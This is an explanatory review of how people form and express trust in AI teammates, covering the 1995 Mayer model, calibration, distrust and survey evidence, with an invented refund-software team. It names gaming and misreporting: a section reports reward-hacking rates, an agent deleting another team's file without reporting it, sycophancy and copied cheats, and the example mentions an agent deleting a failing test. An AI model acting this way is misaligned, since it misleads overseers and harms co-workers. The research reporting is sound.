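# How people form and express trust in AI teammates

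## What does it mean to trust an AI teammate?

A human-AI team is a group in which at least one person and one AI agent work towards a shared goal, have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach it. Such teams are becoming more common in healthcare, logistics and software development. Their human members must repeatedly decide how much to leave to the agent and how closely to check its work. Researchers in organisational psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) treat these decisions as questions of trust. Much of their research starts from a model that three management scholars published in 1995, which concerns people in organisations and does not cover AI.

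### Teammate or tool

Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, adopted this definition of a team after three workshops at which psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists used even the word "trust" to mean different things. An invented team illustrates its conditions. Two engineers, Hanna and Joel, and a coding agent maintain the software an online shop uses to pay refunds. Joel writes down what the shop needs, the agent writes the code, and Hanna decides what to merge into the shared code that the shop runs. All three work towards refunds that arrive on time and in the right amount. Hanna and the agent depend on each other, because its code goes into service only if she merges it and she has nothing to merge until it delivers.

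Researchers disagree about whether such an agent should be called a "teammate". In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 papers with experiments on human-AI teams and found that the term covered very different arrangements. In one experiment, a person and an AI checked faces at the entrance to a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. Most of the papers (34) paired one person with one AI, and in 18 studies the person's job was to accept or reject a recommendation. Hughes and Habli sorted the teams into five main types, according to how members depend on each other, divide roles, lead and communicate, and they question whether findings about one type apply to another. In *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) judge that many of the "AI team members" in experiments are really tools.

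According to the review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants designers to stop thinking of AI as a teammate and build "supertools" instead. He argues that talk of teammates makes it unclear who is responsible and encourages designs that mimic human sociability.

Commercial products have meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent with its own account in the chats, documents and code repositories of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. Over five months it filed bugs and scheduled meetings, sometimes unprompted. Qadri and colleagues call the definition of a teammate "theoretically contentious" but still use the word, without implying that the agent is a person. The 17 users they interviewed had no settled idea of what the agent was and tended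 to feel that it should earn its autonomy gradually. How people perceive an AI may be part of what makes them a team with it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) treats the impression that an AI has agency as a precondition for any sense of teaming with it.

For trust, depending on an AI seems to matter more than what people call it. Whether Hanna thinks of the agent as a colleague or a program, if its refund code is wrong, customers lose money and she spends the weekend finding out why. The shared goal is the less certain condition. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the field by the US National Academies with military work in view, warns against taking it for granted. Goals can diverge when circumstances change fast, and people may distrust an AI that performs well when it acts on information they do not have.

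### The model of 1995

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) tried to explain why one particular person trusts another at work. They argued that earlier research had confused trust with its causes and with the behavior that results from it. They defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", where being vulnerable means having something to lose. The person who trusts (the trustor) expects the other (the trustee) to do something specific that matters to the trustor, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not the trustor can watch or control the trustee.

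This definition excludes much that looks like trust. An employee can cooperate with a colleague she doesn't trust if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Predictability is not enough either. Employees can predict that a boss will always punish whoever brings bad news, so they don't volunteer any. A farmer who plants a crop doesn't trust the weather in this sense, because there is no other party in the relationship. Mayer and colleagues were describing trust in a party that the trustor sees as acting by choice, which is one reason to ask whether their model fits a machine.

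A single decision can illustrate the steps of the model. On a Friday afternoon, the coding agent submits six hundred lines of new refund code. Hanna can merge the code unread or stay and read it.

Hanna's decision depends partly on something unrelated to the agent, her propensity to trust. Mayer and colleagues define this as a stable, general willingness to trust others, which varies with personality, upbringing and culture. It matters most before a person has any information about the trustee, so on the agent's first day Hanna has little else to go on. Later it affects how much weight she gives to what she learns about the agent.

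What she learns concerns the agent's trustworthiness as she perceives it, which in the model has the following parts:

- Ability is the skill and competence that the trustee has for the task at hand. It is specific to a domain. Hanna may think the agent excellent at fixing small bugs and have no idea whether it can handle currency conversion.
- Benevolence is the degree to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants the trustor's good, apart from any selfish motive. If the agent warns Hanna about a problem that would land on her desk, although nobody had set it that task, she may read this as a sign of benevolence.
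- Integrity is the degree to which the trustor believes that the trustee keeps to principles that the trustor accepts. Hanna's team has a rule against weakening a test so that faulty code will pass it. An agent that keeps to the rule when a deadline is close looks like one with integrity. Consistency alone would not do, because an agent could weaken tests every time.

These judgements can vary independently, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor with great skill and a spotless reputation, who may still be the wrong person to tell about mistakes if they have no attachment to the junior colleague and might put the company first. A kind mentor without skill could seriously damage the junior colleague's career. Mayer and colleagues also expected integrity to matter a lot at the start, because reputation and a little observation already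 give some evidence of it, and benevolence to matter more as the two people deal with each other directly.

Propensity and the perceived qualities together produce a level of trust, which is only a willingness to take a risk. Whether Hanna acts on it depends on the perceived risk, by which Mayer and colleagues mean the gains and losses she sees in the situation *apart from* her opinion of the agent. If her trust exceeds the perceived risk, she merges the agent's change without reading it first. She can therefore merge a change to the wording of a help page but read a change to the refund calculation, even though she trusts the agent equally in both cases. The model includes no common scale for trust and risk, so the comparison is hard to take literally, but it explains why behaviour can change while trust stays the same.

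Merging an AI teammate's code without reading it is what Mayer and colleagues call risk-taking in the relationship. Reading every line would be monitoring, which they count as a sign that such risk-taking is missing.

Suppose that Hanna merges and on Saturday the shop pays some customers twice. In the model, this outcome lowers trust indirectly, by changing her perception of the agent's ability, benevolence or integrity, which then affects how much she trusts it at the next decision. A good outcome raises trust in the same way. Which perception changes depends on how she explains the event. If the agent misunderstood how the bank rounds amounts, she will probably think it less able, perhaps only with payments. If she finds that it deleted a failing test, she will doubt its integrity and find it harder to see why she should trust it with anything else. If it did exactly what Joel's faulty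 instructions told it to do, she may not blame it at all. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a middle manager's decision looks inconsistent until the staff learn that it came from senior management.

Tight control can interfere with this loop. If a company's automatic checks block most bad changes, Hanna may credit the checks for the agent's good record and learn little about the agent.

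The model's makers stated its limits. It describes only one-way trust, from one trustor to one trustee, and they did not claim that it holds outside organisations. They also thought the question "Do you trust them?" was incomplete without asking "trust them to do what?"

### Attitude, willingness and action

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See applied this literature to machines such as autopilots and process controllers. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automated system.

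Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this sequence, willingness to be vulnerable is an intention, which comes one step after attitude. For example, Hanna *believes* that the agent's last forty changes caused no trouble. Her *attitude* is a favourable expectation about the next one, her *intention* is to let it through unread, and her *behaviour* is the merge. She could have the favourable attitude without the intention, for instance because she has a free afternoon and great confidence in her own reviewing. Lee and See wanted to keep influences such as workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation separate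 from trust. As a result, their definition leaves out the readiness to expose oneself, which is central to trust for Mayer and colleagues. Lee and See themselves describe Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition as the most widely used.

On either definition, trust is a state of mind, and nobody can observe this felt trust directly. Joel, a manager or a researcher can observe only expressed trust: an answer on a questionnaire, or an action or remark that people take as a sign of felt trust. Interpreting each of these requires different assumptions.

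Researchers usually describe actions towards an AI as reliance or compliance. Reliance means leaving a task or decision to the AI, as Hanna does when she merges without reading. Compliance means following the AI's recommendation or request, as she would if she postponed the release on the agent's advice. Many studies define trust as one or the other. The National Academies committee saw these definitions as an obstacle to progress because they hide how trust develops over many interactions and how it affects cooperation.

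Either trust or reliance can occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite case, in which people use an AI service they do not fully trust because they see no alternative. If Hanna's manager has ordered her to merge everything by five o'clock, we can infer little from her merge about what she thinks of the agent.

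### Trustworthiness, calibration and distrust

Trust is held by the person who trusts, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. In the phrasing that Toreini and colleagues adopt, an AI system is trustworthy if it has properties that justify placing trust in it. The 1995 model contains *perceived* trustworthiness, which may not match how trustworthy the trustee actually is.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the AI is. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, which Lee and See call overtrust, can lead to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's capabilities can lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that might have helped them.

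Calibration also depends on how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, which Lee and See call resolution, and on whether that trust attaches to particular functions and moments, which they call specificity. An engineer who trusts the agent "about 80 per cent" for everything may be right on average but wrong about both the help page and the refunds. The National Academies chapter cites studies in which good calibration was not enough for superior performance, and explains that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases.

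Distrust has been defined in more than one way. Lee and See use the word for trust that is too low for what the machine can do. For Tielman and colleagues, a trustor distrusts a trustee when she refuses to be vulnerable *because* she believes the trustee may not act in her interest. That is a definite expectation of harm, which differs from having no trust yet. On the agent's first day, Hanna neither trusts nor distrusts it. After the incident with the deleted test, she may well distrust it, and a week of clean code might not be enough to restore her trust. The National Academies committee pointed to a theoretical argument and some newer evidence that distrust is related to trust but separate from it. When highly reliable automation fails, people's trust afterwards tends to split into two clusters, and their general propensity to trust does not explain the split well. A single scale from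 low to high trust may miss this.

### Cognitive and affective trust

People also trust for different reasons. McAllister (1995) distinguished two of them in a study of 194 managers and professionals, *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*. Cognitive trust rests on a judgement that the other person is competent and reliable, which a track record or a professional qualification can support. Affective trust rests on emotional bonds and a sense of mutual care. McAllister expected affective trust to grow where colleagues meet often and where one helps the other beyond what the job demands, because people see such help as a personal choice.

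The two forms should also lead to different behaviour. McAllister predicted that a manager with high cognitive trust in a colleague would spend little effort checking up on that colleague or working around him. Affective trust, he argued, makes people attentive to a colleague's needs and ready to help. He thought some cognitive trust usually has to develop before affective trust, since a favour from an unreliable colleague looks like ingratiation. Once affective trust is strong, though, it can last after the original reasons for it are gone, and people explain away lapses that would have alarmed them earlier.

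Hanna's trust in the coding agent after forty clean changes is cognitive. If she has come to feel that the agent looks out for her, and forgives the double refunds for that reason, she is showing affective trust, which may be poorly calibrated. The distinction is influential, but Legood and colleagues (2023) concluded from a critical review and meta-analysis that researchers studying affective trust should not use McAllister's definitions or questionnaire scales, because these do not adequately separate the two bases of trust.

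### Human-played AI

Many experiments on trust in AI teammates use a "Wizard of Oz" design. Researchers tell participants that one member of the team is an AI, but a person plays the part, usually out of sight and under instructions to behave as a machine would. Qadri and colleagues list this design among the usual methods of earlier work, along with single-user chatbots and video-game bots. They add that the teams were often groups of strangers brought together for the study.

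The method let researchers study teammates that engineers could not yet build, and it lets them closely control what the "AI" does. It can also isolate the effect of labeling a teammate as an AI. Schmutz and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Musick and colleagues in which all participants worked with humans, but some believed that an AI was on their team. Those participants reported that communication with the AI was difficult and that it held back the team's shared understanding of the task. Because there was no AI, Schmutz and colleagues attribute these reports mainly to the participants' own views.

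When a person plays the part of the AI, the results are a weak guide to how people respond to a real AI over time. In the 1995 model, outcomes feed back into trust, and a human player brings human common sense and makes human mistakes. A real coding agent may fail in ways that no human player would think to imitate, such as writing six hundred lines of tidy code that rely on a function that does not exist.

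## Can an AI have ability, benevolence and integrity?

Mayer and colleagues proposed ability, benevolence and integrity as grounds for trusting people. Ability applies to machines with little change. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply because they concern what a person wants and which principles they hold, and it is unclear whether a coding agent has wants or principles. Most researchers have kept these terms, or similar ones, but changed their meanings.

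### Ability

An AI's ability is what it can do, and a teammate can judge it much as she would judge a colleague's, by looking at the work. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) includes in ability, besides average performance, whether the model performs equally well for different groups of people, holds up when its data change or somebody tampers with them, and can improve with users' input. For the refund agent in Hanna and Joel's team, that could mean writing equally sound code for customers in every country and continuing to work when a bank changes its file format.

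Liao and Sundar also distinguish a model's real performance from the figures that describe it. They call a score on test data a trustworthiness cue, their term for any information in a system that can contribute to a user's judgement of trust. People examine some cues carefully and judge others by rules of thumb, some of which are poor guides to ability. Research they review suggests that people assume an AI is capable if it explains itself, without considering the content of the explanation. People also treat an AI's agreement with their own judgement as a sign of high ability. This may be acceptable for experts, but it misleads novices, whose own judgement is unreliable.

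An AI agent is less like a colleague when Hanna generalises from one task to another. She can assume that an engineer who has rewritten a payment system knows how to check that a function exists, but she cannot safely assume this of an agent that has done the same. The vendor can also replace the model behind the agent overnight and keep its name and account, in which case a different system made the forty clean changes she has on record.

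### Benevolence

There is no agreed way to check whether a coding agent has good intentions toward people, so researchers usually consider the intentions of those who built it. Lee and See use the term *purpose* for why the designers developed the automation and what they meant it to do. Liao and Sundar use *intention benevolence* for the degree of benevolence behind the technology's creation. This includes the intended use, such as serving users' values, and what they call intended compliance, such as a design that protects privacy.

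Hanna's evidence for this would come mostly second-hand, from the vendor's documentation, an outside audit and other customers' reviews. She might also learn something from when the agent offers help and when it holds back. A vendor can easily write a kind statement of purpose, so Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry prefer "expensive" cues, such as certification from an established review board. They borrow the idea from evolutionary psychology, where a signal is reliable if it is too difficult to send for those who lack the quality it indicates. They concede that small companies might not be able to afford such cues.

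Even an honest statement of purpose is a weak substitute for benevolence between people. In Mayer and colleagues' example of a mentor, benevolence depends on the mentor's attachment to one junior colleague. Nobody at the vendor has that attachment to Hanna, because nobody there has heard of her. The company may have built the agent for the good of engineers in general, but she can infer little from that about whether the agent will submit six hundred lines on a Friday afternoon.

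An AI agent can also have mixed purposes. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, assume that AI agents are "designed systems" which, unlike people, do not set their own higher-order goals. Such an agent serves its human teammates, but it probably also has goals, such as profit, that serve its designers, who are not in the team. If the vendor charges by the amount of code the agent writes, for example, an agent that writes six hundred lines where sixty would do is serving the vendor rather than Hanna.

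Gupta and colleagues expect an AI agent to start with its designers' goals and, as it learns on the job, to take on some of the goals of the people it works with. How far it does so depends on its role. An assistant will probably adapt to its user, whereas an AI "coach" could push people more assertively towards the goals it started with. If this is right, the designers' reasons for building an agent become weaker evidence of its benevolence the longer it has been in a team.

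### Integrity

Researchers who apply integrity to AI look at how the machine works. Liao and Sundar define *process integrity* as how appropriate a model's way of operating or deciding is for achieving the user's goal. Their examples are avoiding flawed logic, optimising for the right goal, and agreeing with known processes in the field. A diagnostic model would lack process integrity if it reached the right answer from the hospital name printed in the corner of a lung scan rather than from the shadow on the lung. Better process often improves results, but Liao and Sundar treat process integrity as a separate basis of trust because it concerns the system's dispositions rather than its outcomes.

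A human teammate can sometimes get good evidence of how an AI agent reached a result. For example, Hanna might see that all the tests passed, then find in the agent's log that it had edited one of them first.

But a process can suit its goal without being a principle that someone keeps. A thermostat's process suits its goal, and nobody credits a thermostat with integrity. Integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense is easiest to see when keeping to a principle is difficult, and an agent that leaves a failing test unchanged an hour before a release comes closer to it than a thermostat does. Integrity also depends on whose principles the agent keeps. The 1995 definition requires principles that the trustor accepts, and Liao and Sundar agree that the standard should depend on the context and the user. A coding agent receives instructions from its vendor, from Joel and from Hanna, and these may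 conflict.

Researchers disagree most about consistency. Mayer and colleagues held that it is not enough for integrity. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (Choung, David and Ross, 2022) describes a model of trust in technology by McKnight and colleagues (2011) that replaces integrity with reliability (the consistency of operation), ability with functionality, and benevolence with helpfulness. Lee and See put reliability under performance, next to ability. Toreini and colleagues follow the management scholars Dietz and Den Hartog, who make predictability a fourth quality that reinforces the other three.

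### How the translations line up

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) presents a questionnaire that people use to rate robots and other agents. Its two main parts are performance trust, which covers whether the machine is reliable and competent, and moral trust, which covers whether it is transparent, ethical and benevolent. Tielman and colleagues explain "benevolent" as acting in good faith and for the benefit of the trustor.

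The earlier version of the Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), from 2021, has four groups of items, none of them for benevolence. The HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on people and robots, lists the 16 items in its entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). Malle and Ullman had cut them down from 62. The moral half consists of "sincere" items (sincere, genuine, candid, authentic) and "ethical" items (ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity), so a study that uses this version cannot measure benevolence separately. According to the database's entry on the newer version, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust – version 2* (2024), the paper on that version reports no test of the measure's factor structure, reliability or validity, and refers readers to Ullman's dissertation for much of the development work.

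| Model of 1995 | Lee and See | Liao and Sundar | Malle and Ullman, newer version | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does, including how reliably | Ability: what the model can do, including fairness and robustness | Performance trust: competent, reliable | McKnight and colleagues pair reliability with integrity |
| Integrity | Process: how the automation operates and whether this suits the user's goals | Process integrity: how the model decides | Moral trust: ethical, transparent | A process can suit a goal without following any moral principle; transparency is not one of the 1995 qualities |
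| Benevolence | Purpose: why the designers developed it | Intention benevolence: what its makers built it for | Moral trust: benevolent | Purpose and intention belong to the makers; Malle and Ullman ask about the machine itself |

Performance, process and purpose began as a separate scheme for machines, in a study that Lee and Moray published in 1992, three years before the model of Mayer and colleagues. Later writers matched them to ability, benevolence and integrity in people. This may explain why the match is good for ability but loose for the other two.

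The row for benevolence has the most serious mismatch. Liao and Sundar limit their theory to trust in the model and exclude trust in the company that produces it, but they list intention benevolence, which is a fact about the company, among the model's attributes. Toreini and colleagues keep the two more separate by adopting a scheme with its own heading for "environmental" qualities, which include whether the institution behind a technology can keep its promises.

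These differences matter when somebody compares results. Two experiments may both report that "integrity" raised trust in an AI, but if one told participants that the AI was honest and the other showed them that its algorithm suited the task, they tested different things under the same name.

### The objection from missing intentions

Some philosophers think that the translations cannot succeed, because trust in the full sense requires someone who can mean well or ill. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) is the classic statement of this view. It argues that people who trust depend on another's good will and so can be betrayed, while people who merely rely on something can only be disappointed. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would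 not have let them down.

Later philosophers disagreed with Baier about good will but kept the distinction between trust and reliance. Richard Holton, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), argued that the difference is that someone who trusts is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails and grateful if they come through. Katherine Hawley, in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), argued that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Mark Ryan, applying the debate to machines in *In AI We Trust* (2020), argued that people can rely on an AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotional states and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. In his view, calling an AI trustworthy draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who develop and use it.

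According to this argument, a machine can't have benevolence or integrity. Benevolence means wanting someone's good, and integrity means holding to principles. Both require intentions, which a machine lacks. McKnight and colleagues accepted much the same premise when they wrote that technology lacks volition and moral agency. That leaves only ability, which people can rely on without trusting the machine. Anything that looks like trust in the machine's good will, the argument goes, must be either a mistake or trust in its makers.

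The "contractual" trust that Tielman and colleagues describe fits this conclusion well. It is the belief that a trustee will keep to a specific contract, such as a requirement from the European guidelines for trustworthy AI. When the trustee is an AI system, the contract obliges its *developer*. Hawley would presumably recognise this as trust, since the developer has the commitment.

Still, placing all the trust in the makers doesn't help Hanna much, because her vendor may be decent and have no idea what the agent will do with her refund code. The premise that machines lack intentions may also stop being true. Gupta and colleagues say their own assumption about goals may or may not hold in future. They add that employees don't act only on their own motives either, because they have to align their goals with the organisation's. A bank clerk who treats customers fairly because the bank insists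 on it isn't being dishonest.

The usual reply to the philosophers is that, in the 1995 model, *perceived* trustworthiness produces trust, whatever the nature of the machine. If Hanna believes that the agent looks out for her, the belief will affect what she does, whether or not it is true. Liao and Sundar reason this way when they call trust a human judgement and point out that different people can judge the same technology differently.

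Choung and colleagues report evidence that people do apply human categories to some machines. Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015) compared a scale for trust in people with a scale for trust in technology, and found that the human scale predicted the relevant outcomes better when the technology seemed more human. This result qualifies an earlier paper, which McKnight co-wrote, that distinguished technology from moral agents.

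The reply is right about what drives trust, but it doesn't show that the trust is ever warranted, which was the philosophers' question. A designer can make an agent with no good will seem more benevolent by giving it a warmer tone of voice. Liao and Sundar recognize this danger and call a cue "warranted" only if its makers use it truthfully, it reflects a real attribute of the model, and it leads users to well-calibrated trust. They suggest testing calibration by changing the attribute and seeing whether trust changes with it. This is simple for ability, because a researcher can swap in a weaker model. But to change benevolence as they define it, the researcher would have to change why somebody built the system. Participants could learn of that change only by being told, so the test would show whether they believe what they are told.

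### Do people tell the three apart?

If people judge the three qualities separately, their answers to questionnaires should show it. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. Each question gets a "loading" on each group, and a loading near 1 means the question is strongly associated with that group.

Choung and colleagues surveyed 640 people in the United States in April 2021, with quotas for gender, age and race. Respondents rated "smart technologies" in general on 11 statements that the researchers had written to cover benevolence, integrity and competence. The statements formed two factors. The first, which the researchers named human-like trust, contained all the statements on benevolence and integrity, including "Smart technologies care about our well-being" (loading 0.92) and one about being honest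 and not abusing information (0.82). The second, functionality trust, contained the five statements on competence, with loadings from 0.76 to 0.92.

The results for individual items bear on the dispute about consistency. Choung and colleagues had classed "reliable" and "dependable" as competence, and both loaded strongly on functionality. The statement that smart technologies keep their commitments and deliver on their promises, which they had classed as integrity, was the least clear case. It loaded at 0.60 on human-like trust and at 0.29 on functionality, so respondents treated keeping promises as partly a matter of whether the technology works.

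The two kinds of trust were strongly correlated (0.75). They had similar total effects on people's intention to use the technology, though the effect of functionality trust was somewhat larger (0.42 against 0.36). Choung and colleagues describe their method inconsistently, as principal components analysis in the text and as principal axis factoring, with a different rotation, in the note to the table. The table also lists one competence statement twice, with different loadings. Neither error is likely to explain such a clean split between the two kinds of trust.

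A newer survey seems to suggest the opposite. In *The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied how adolescents' views of AI relate to the jobs they want. The 836 students, average age 14, came from one middle school in southwest China. They rated ten statements: four on competence ("My AI is competent and effective in its interactions with me"), three on benevolence ("I believe that my AI would act in my best interest") and three on integrity ("My AI is truthful in its dealings with me"). A model with three separate factors fitted the answers well. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.05, and Wang and colleagues accepted values below 0.08. Its CFI and TLI, which approach 1 as the fit improves, were both 0.99.

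The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of analysis. Choung and colleagues ran an *exploratory* analysis, which derives the groups from the answers. Wang and colleagues ran a *confirmatory* one, which tests whether the answers are compatible with a structure chosen in advance. They report no comparison model that merges benevolence and integrity, and a three-factor model can fit very well even when two of its factors are almost perfectly correlated. The students' answers may in fact have been closely related, because Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 for all ten statements together. Wang and colleagues went on to use trust in AI as a single variable.

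The wording of the statements may also have made a difference. It is hard to judge whether smart technologies as a class are honest separately from whether they are caring. It is easier to do this for "my AI", which sounds like something the respondent has used. The samples also differed in age, country and language, and the Americans answered in 2021, before ChatGPT, when the most conversational AI that most people knew was a voice assistant. Two surveys can't separate the effects of these differences. A better test would fit the two-factor and three-factor models to the same answers, from people who have worked with the same AI for several weeks.

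Even if benevolence and integrity clearly merged in a factor analysis, they could still be separate qualities. Arm length and leg length would merge too, because people with long arms tend to have long legs. The respondents in the American survey may understand that a machine could be honest but uncaring without ever having encountered one. Experiments that change one quality at a time are a better test of whether people distinguish the two. So far, there is reasonably good evidence that people separate an AI's ability from its apparent character, but only weak evidence that they divide its character further.

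### Conduct that resembles integrity

Besides studying people's perceptions, researchers can observe what AI agents do when cheating would be easier than doing the job. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of "reward hacking", where an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan published the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

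*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates run from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

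These rates measure how the agents behaved, not what any teammate thought of them. An agent that cheats well passes the automatic checks, so a colleague who sees only the green tick may rate it as both able and honest. Hanna would have to read the log to learn otherwise, which is the monitoring that her trust was supposed to spare her.

It is also debatable whether cheating in such tests is a failure of *integrity*. The agent that deleted the file may have broken a principle, cared too little about the other team, or been unable to work out who was using what. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor reads the full record of the model's reasoning and actions, but it may miss cases, so the institute treats the resulting figures as lower bounds.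 A definition based on explicit rules is easy to apply, but it can't cover a principle that Hanna's team holds and has never written down.

Gray Swan also measures some conduct that is closer to benevolence. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and 30.7 per cent for "dark patterns", which is manipulative design that steers people against their own interests. The same model cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model from the same month, cheated in 8.0 per cent. This gap is a problem for the view that trust in an AI is really trust in its makers, because someone who trusted Google would still not know which rate to expect.

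A single cheating rate for each model may suggest more consistency than the model has. In a person, integrity is supposed to hold steady across situations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The experiments varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work. When agents saw no earlier submissions and learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, they cheated 33 per cent of the time. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone.

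The effect also lasted after the example was gone. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if their earlier record had been empty. Labelling the cheat "rejected" offered little protection, since most agents still copied it. People copy bad colleagues too, but few honest engineers would start faking tests within minutes of seeing somebody else do it. If Hanna's company gives her coding agent a second agent to work with, what she has learned about the first agent's integrity may no longer apply.

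## How does trust in a new AI teammate form, and is it lower than trust in a human?

On a new agent's first day, Hanna has no log or record of clean changes to help her decide how closely to watch it. She can rely only on her general readiness to trust, her ideas about AI, and what her manager said when announcing the agent. Once they start working together, she can also consider how well it performs, how it communicates, and whether it seems to care about the people around it.

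Many researchers have predicted that people will trust a new AI less than a new human colleague with the same job. Experimental support is mixed. Where experiments find a gap, it is a fraction of a point on a five-point scale, and the "AI" in them was a person, a simple program or a few lines of text.

### Before any work together

Mayer and colleagues expected propensity to trust to matter most when people know nothing yet about the trustee. For AI, researchers often measure a narrower version, the tendency to trust technology. In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) measured this tendency in two experiments with student teams, some of which had a member the others believed to be an AI. In the teams of three, it had a correlation of 0.21 with trust in teammates, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation. In the teams of two, the correlation was not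 significant. Both results combine teams with and without a supposed AI, so they may understate how much propensity matters when people believe a teammate is an AI.

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and Differences between Human–Human and Human–Automation Trust*, argued that people expect automation to be nearly perfect but expect human advisers to make mistakes. If that holds for AI teammates, people might initially trust a new agent's competence more than a new colleague's. Before their experiments, Georganta and Ulfert predicted that people would be cautious, because they have little shared experience with an AI and cannot see how it works. Afterwards, to explain why one form of trust was lower, they suggested that people may have expected too much of the AI and felt let down. They had not asked participants what they expected, and they concede that participants may have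 imagined very different things.

The word "AI" can also mark the newcomer as an outsider. According to social categorisation theory, people sort others into members of their own group and outsiders, and trust members more easily. Georganta and Ulfert expected people to see an AI as an outsider, whatever its job in the team.

Calling an AI "a new teammate" may create different expectations from calling it "a new tool". *What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, 2026) compares the roles of teammate, support and tool, and examines whether the role affects people's acceptance of an AI by changing the kind of mind they perceive in it. Psychologists divide such perceptions into agency, the capacity to plan, remember and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. People generally credit AI with plenty of agency and little experience, according to research summarised in *From doubt to trust* (Qi, Yan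 and Ren, 2026). The premise of *What's in a Name?* is that use of the word "teammate" has grown faster than the evidence about it, which seems fair. The word might raise trust by suggesting a shared goal, but it might also lower trust later if people come to expect care that the agent never shows.

### Competence and warmth

People can start to judge a new teammate once they have seen it work. Social psychologists have found that people quickly judge strangers on competence and warmth. Competence is close to ability in the 1995 model. Warmth overlaps with benevolence but is broader, since it also includes friendliness and sincerity.

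Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, tested whether these judgements predict how receptive people are to an AI teammate. They asked 536 US university graduates to think of a team they knew, watch a short video of an AI and imagine it joining that team. The eight AIs included the commercial robot Pepper, IBM's Watson and robots from *Interstellar* and *Star Wars*. The researchers made two of the eight for the study, both animated virtual agents. Vero politely explained that a certain movement meant it was listening, while Rove explained that the movement meant the conversation was not worth its computing power.

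The viewers distinguished competence from warmth. On scales from 1 to 5, Watson had the highest average for competence (4.38) but one of the lowest for warmth (3.11). Pepper had the lowest average for competence (3.05) and a fairly high one for warmth (3.64). Both ratings predicted whether people would accept the AI as a teammate, with standardised coefficients of 0.45 for competence and 0.35 for warmth. Among people who found an AI equally competent, those whose warmth rating was one standard deviation higher were about a third of a standard deviation more accepting. Competence was a much stronger predictor than warmth of willingness to use the AI's knowledge (0.58 against 0.24).

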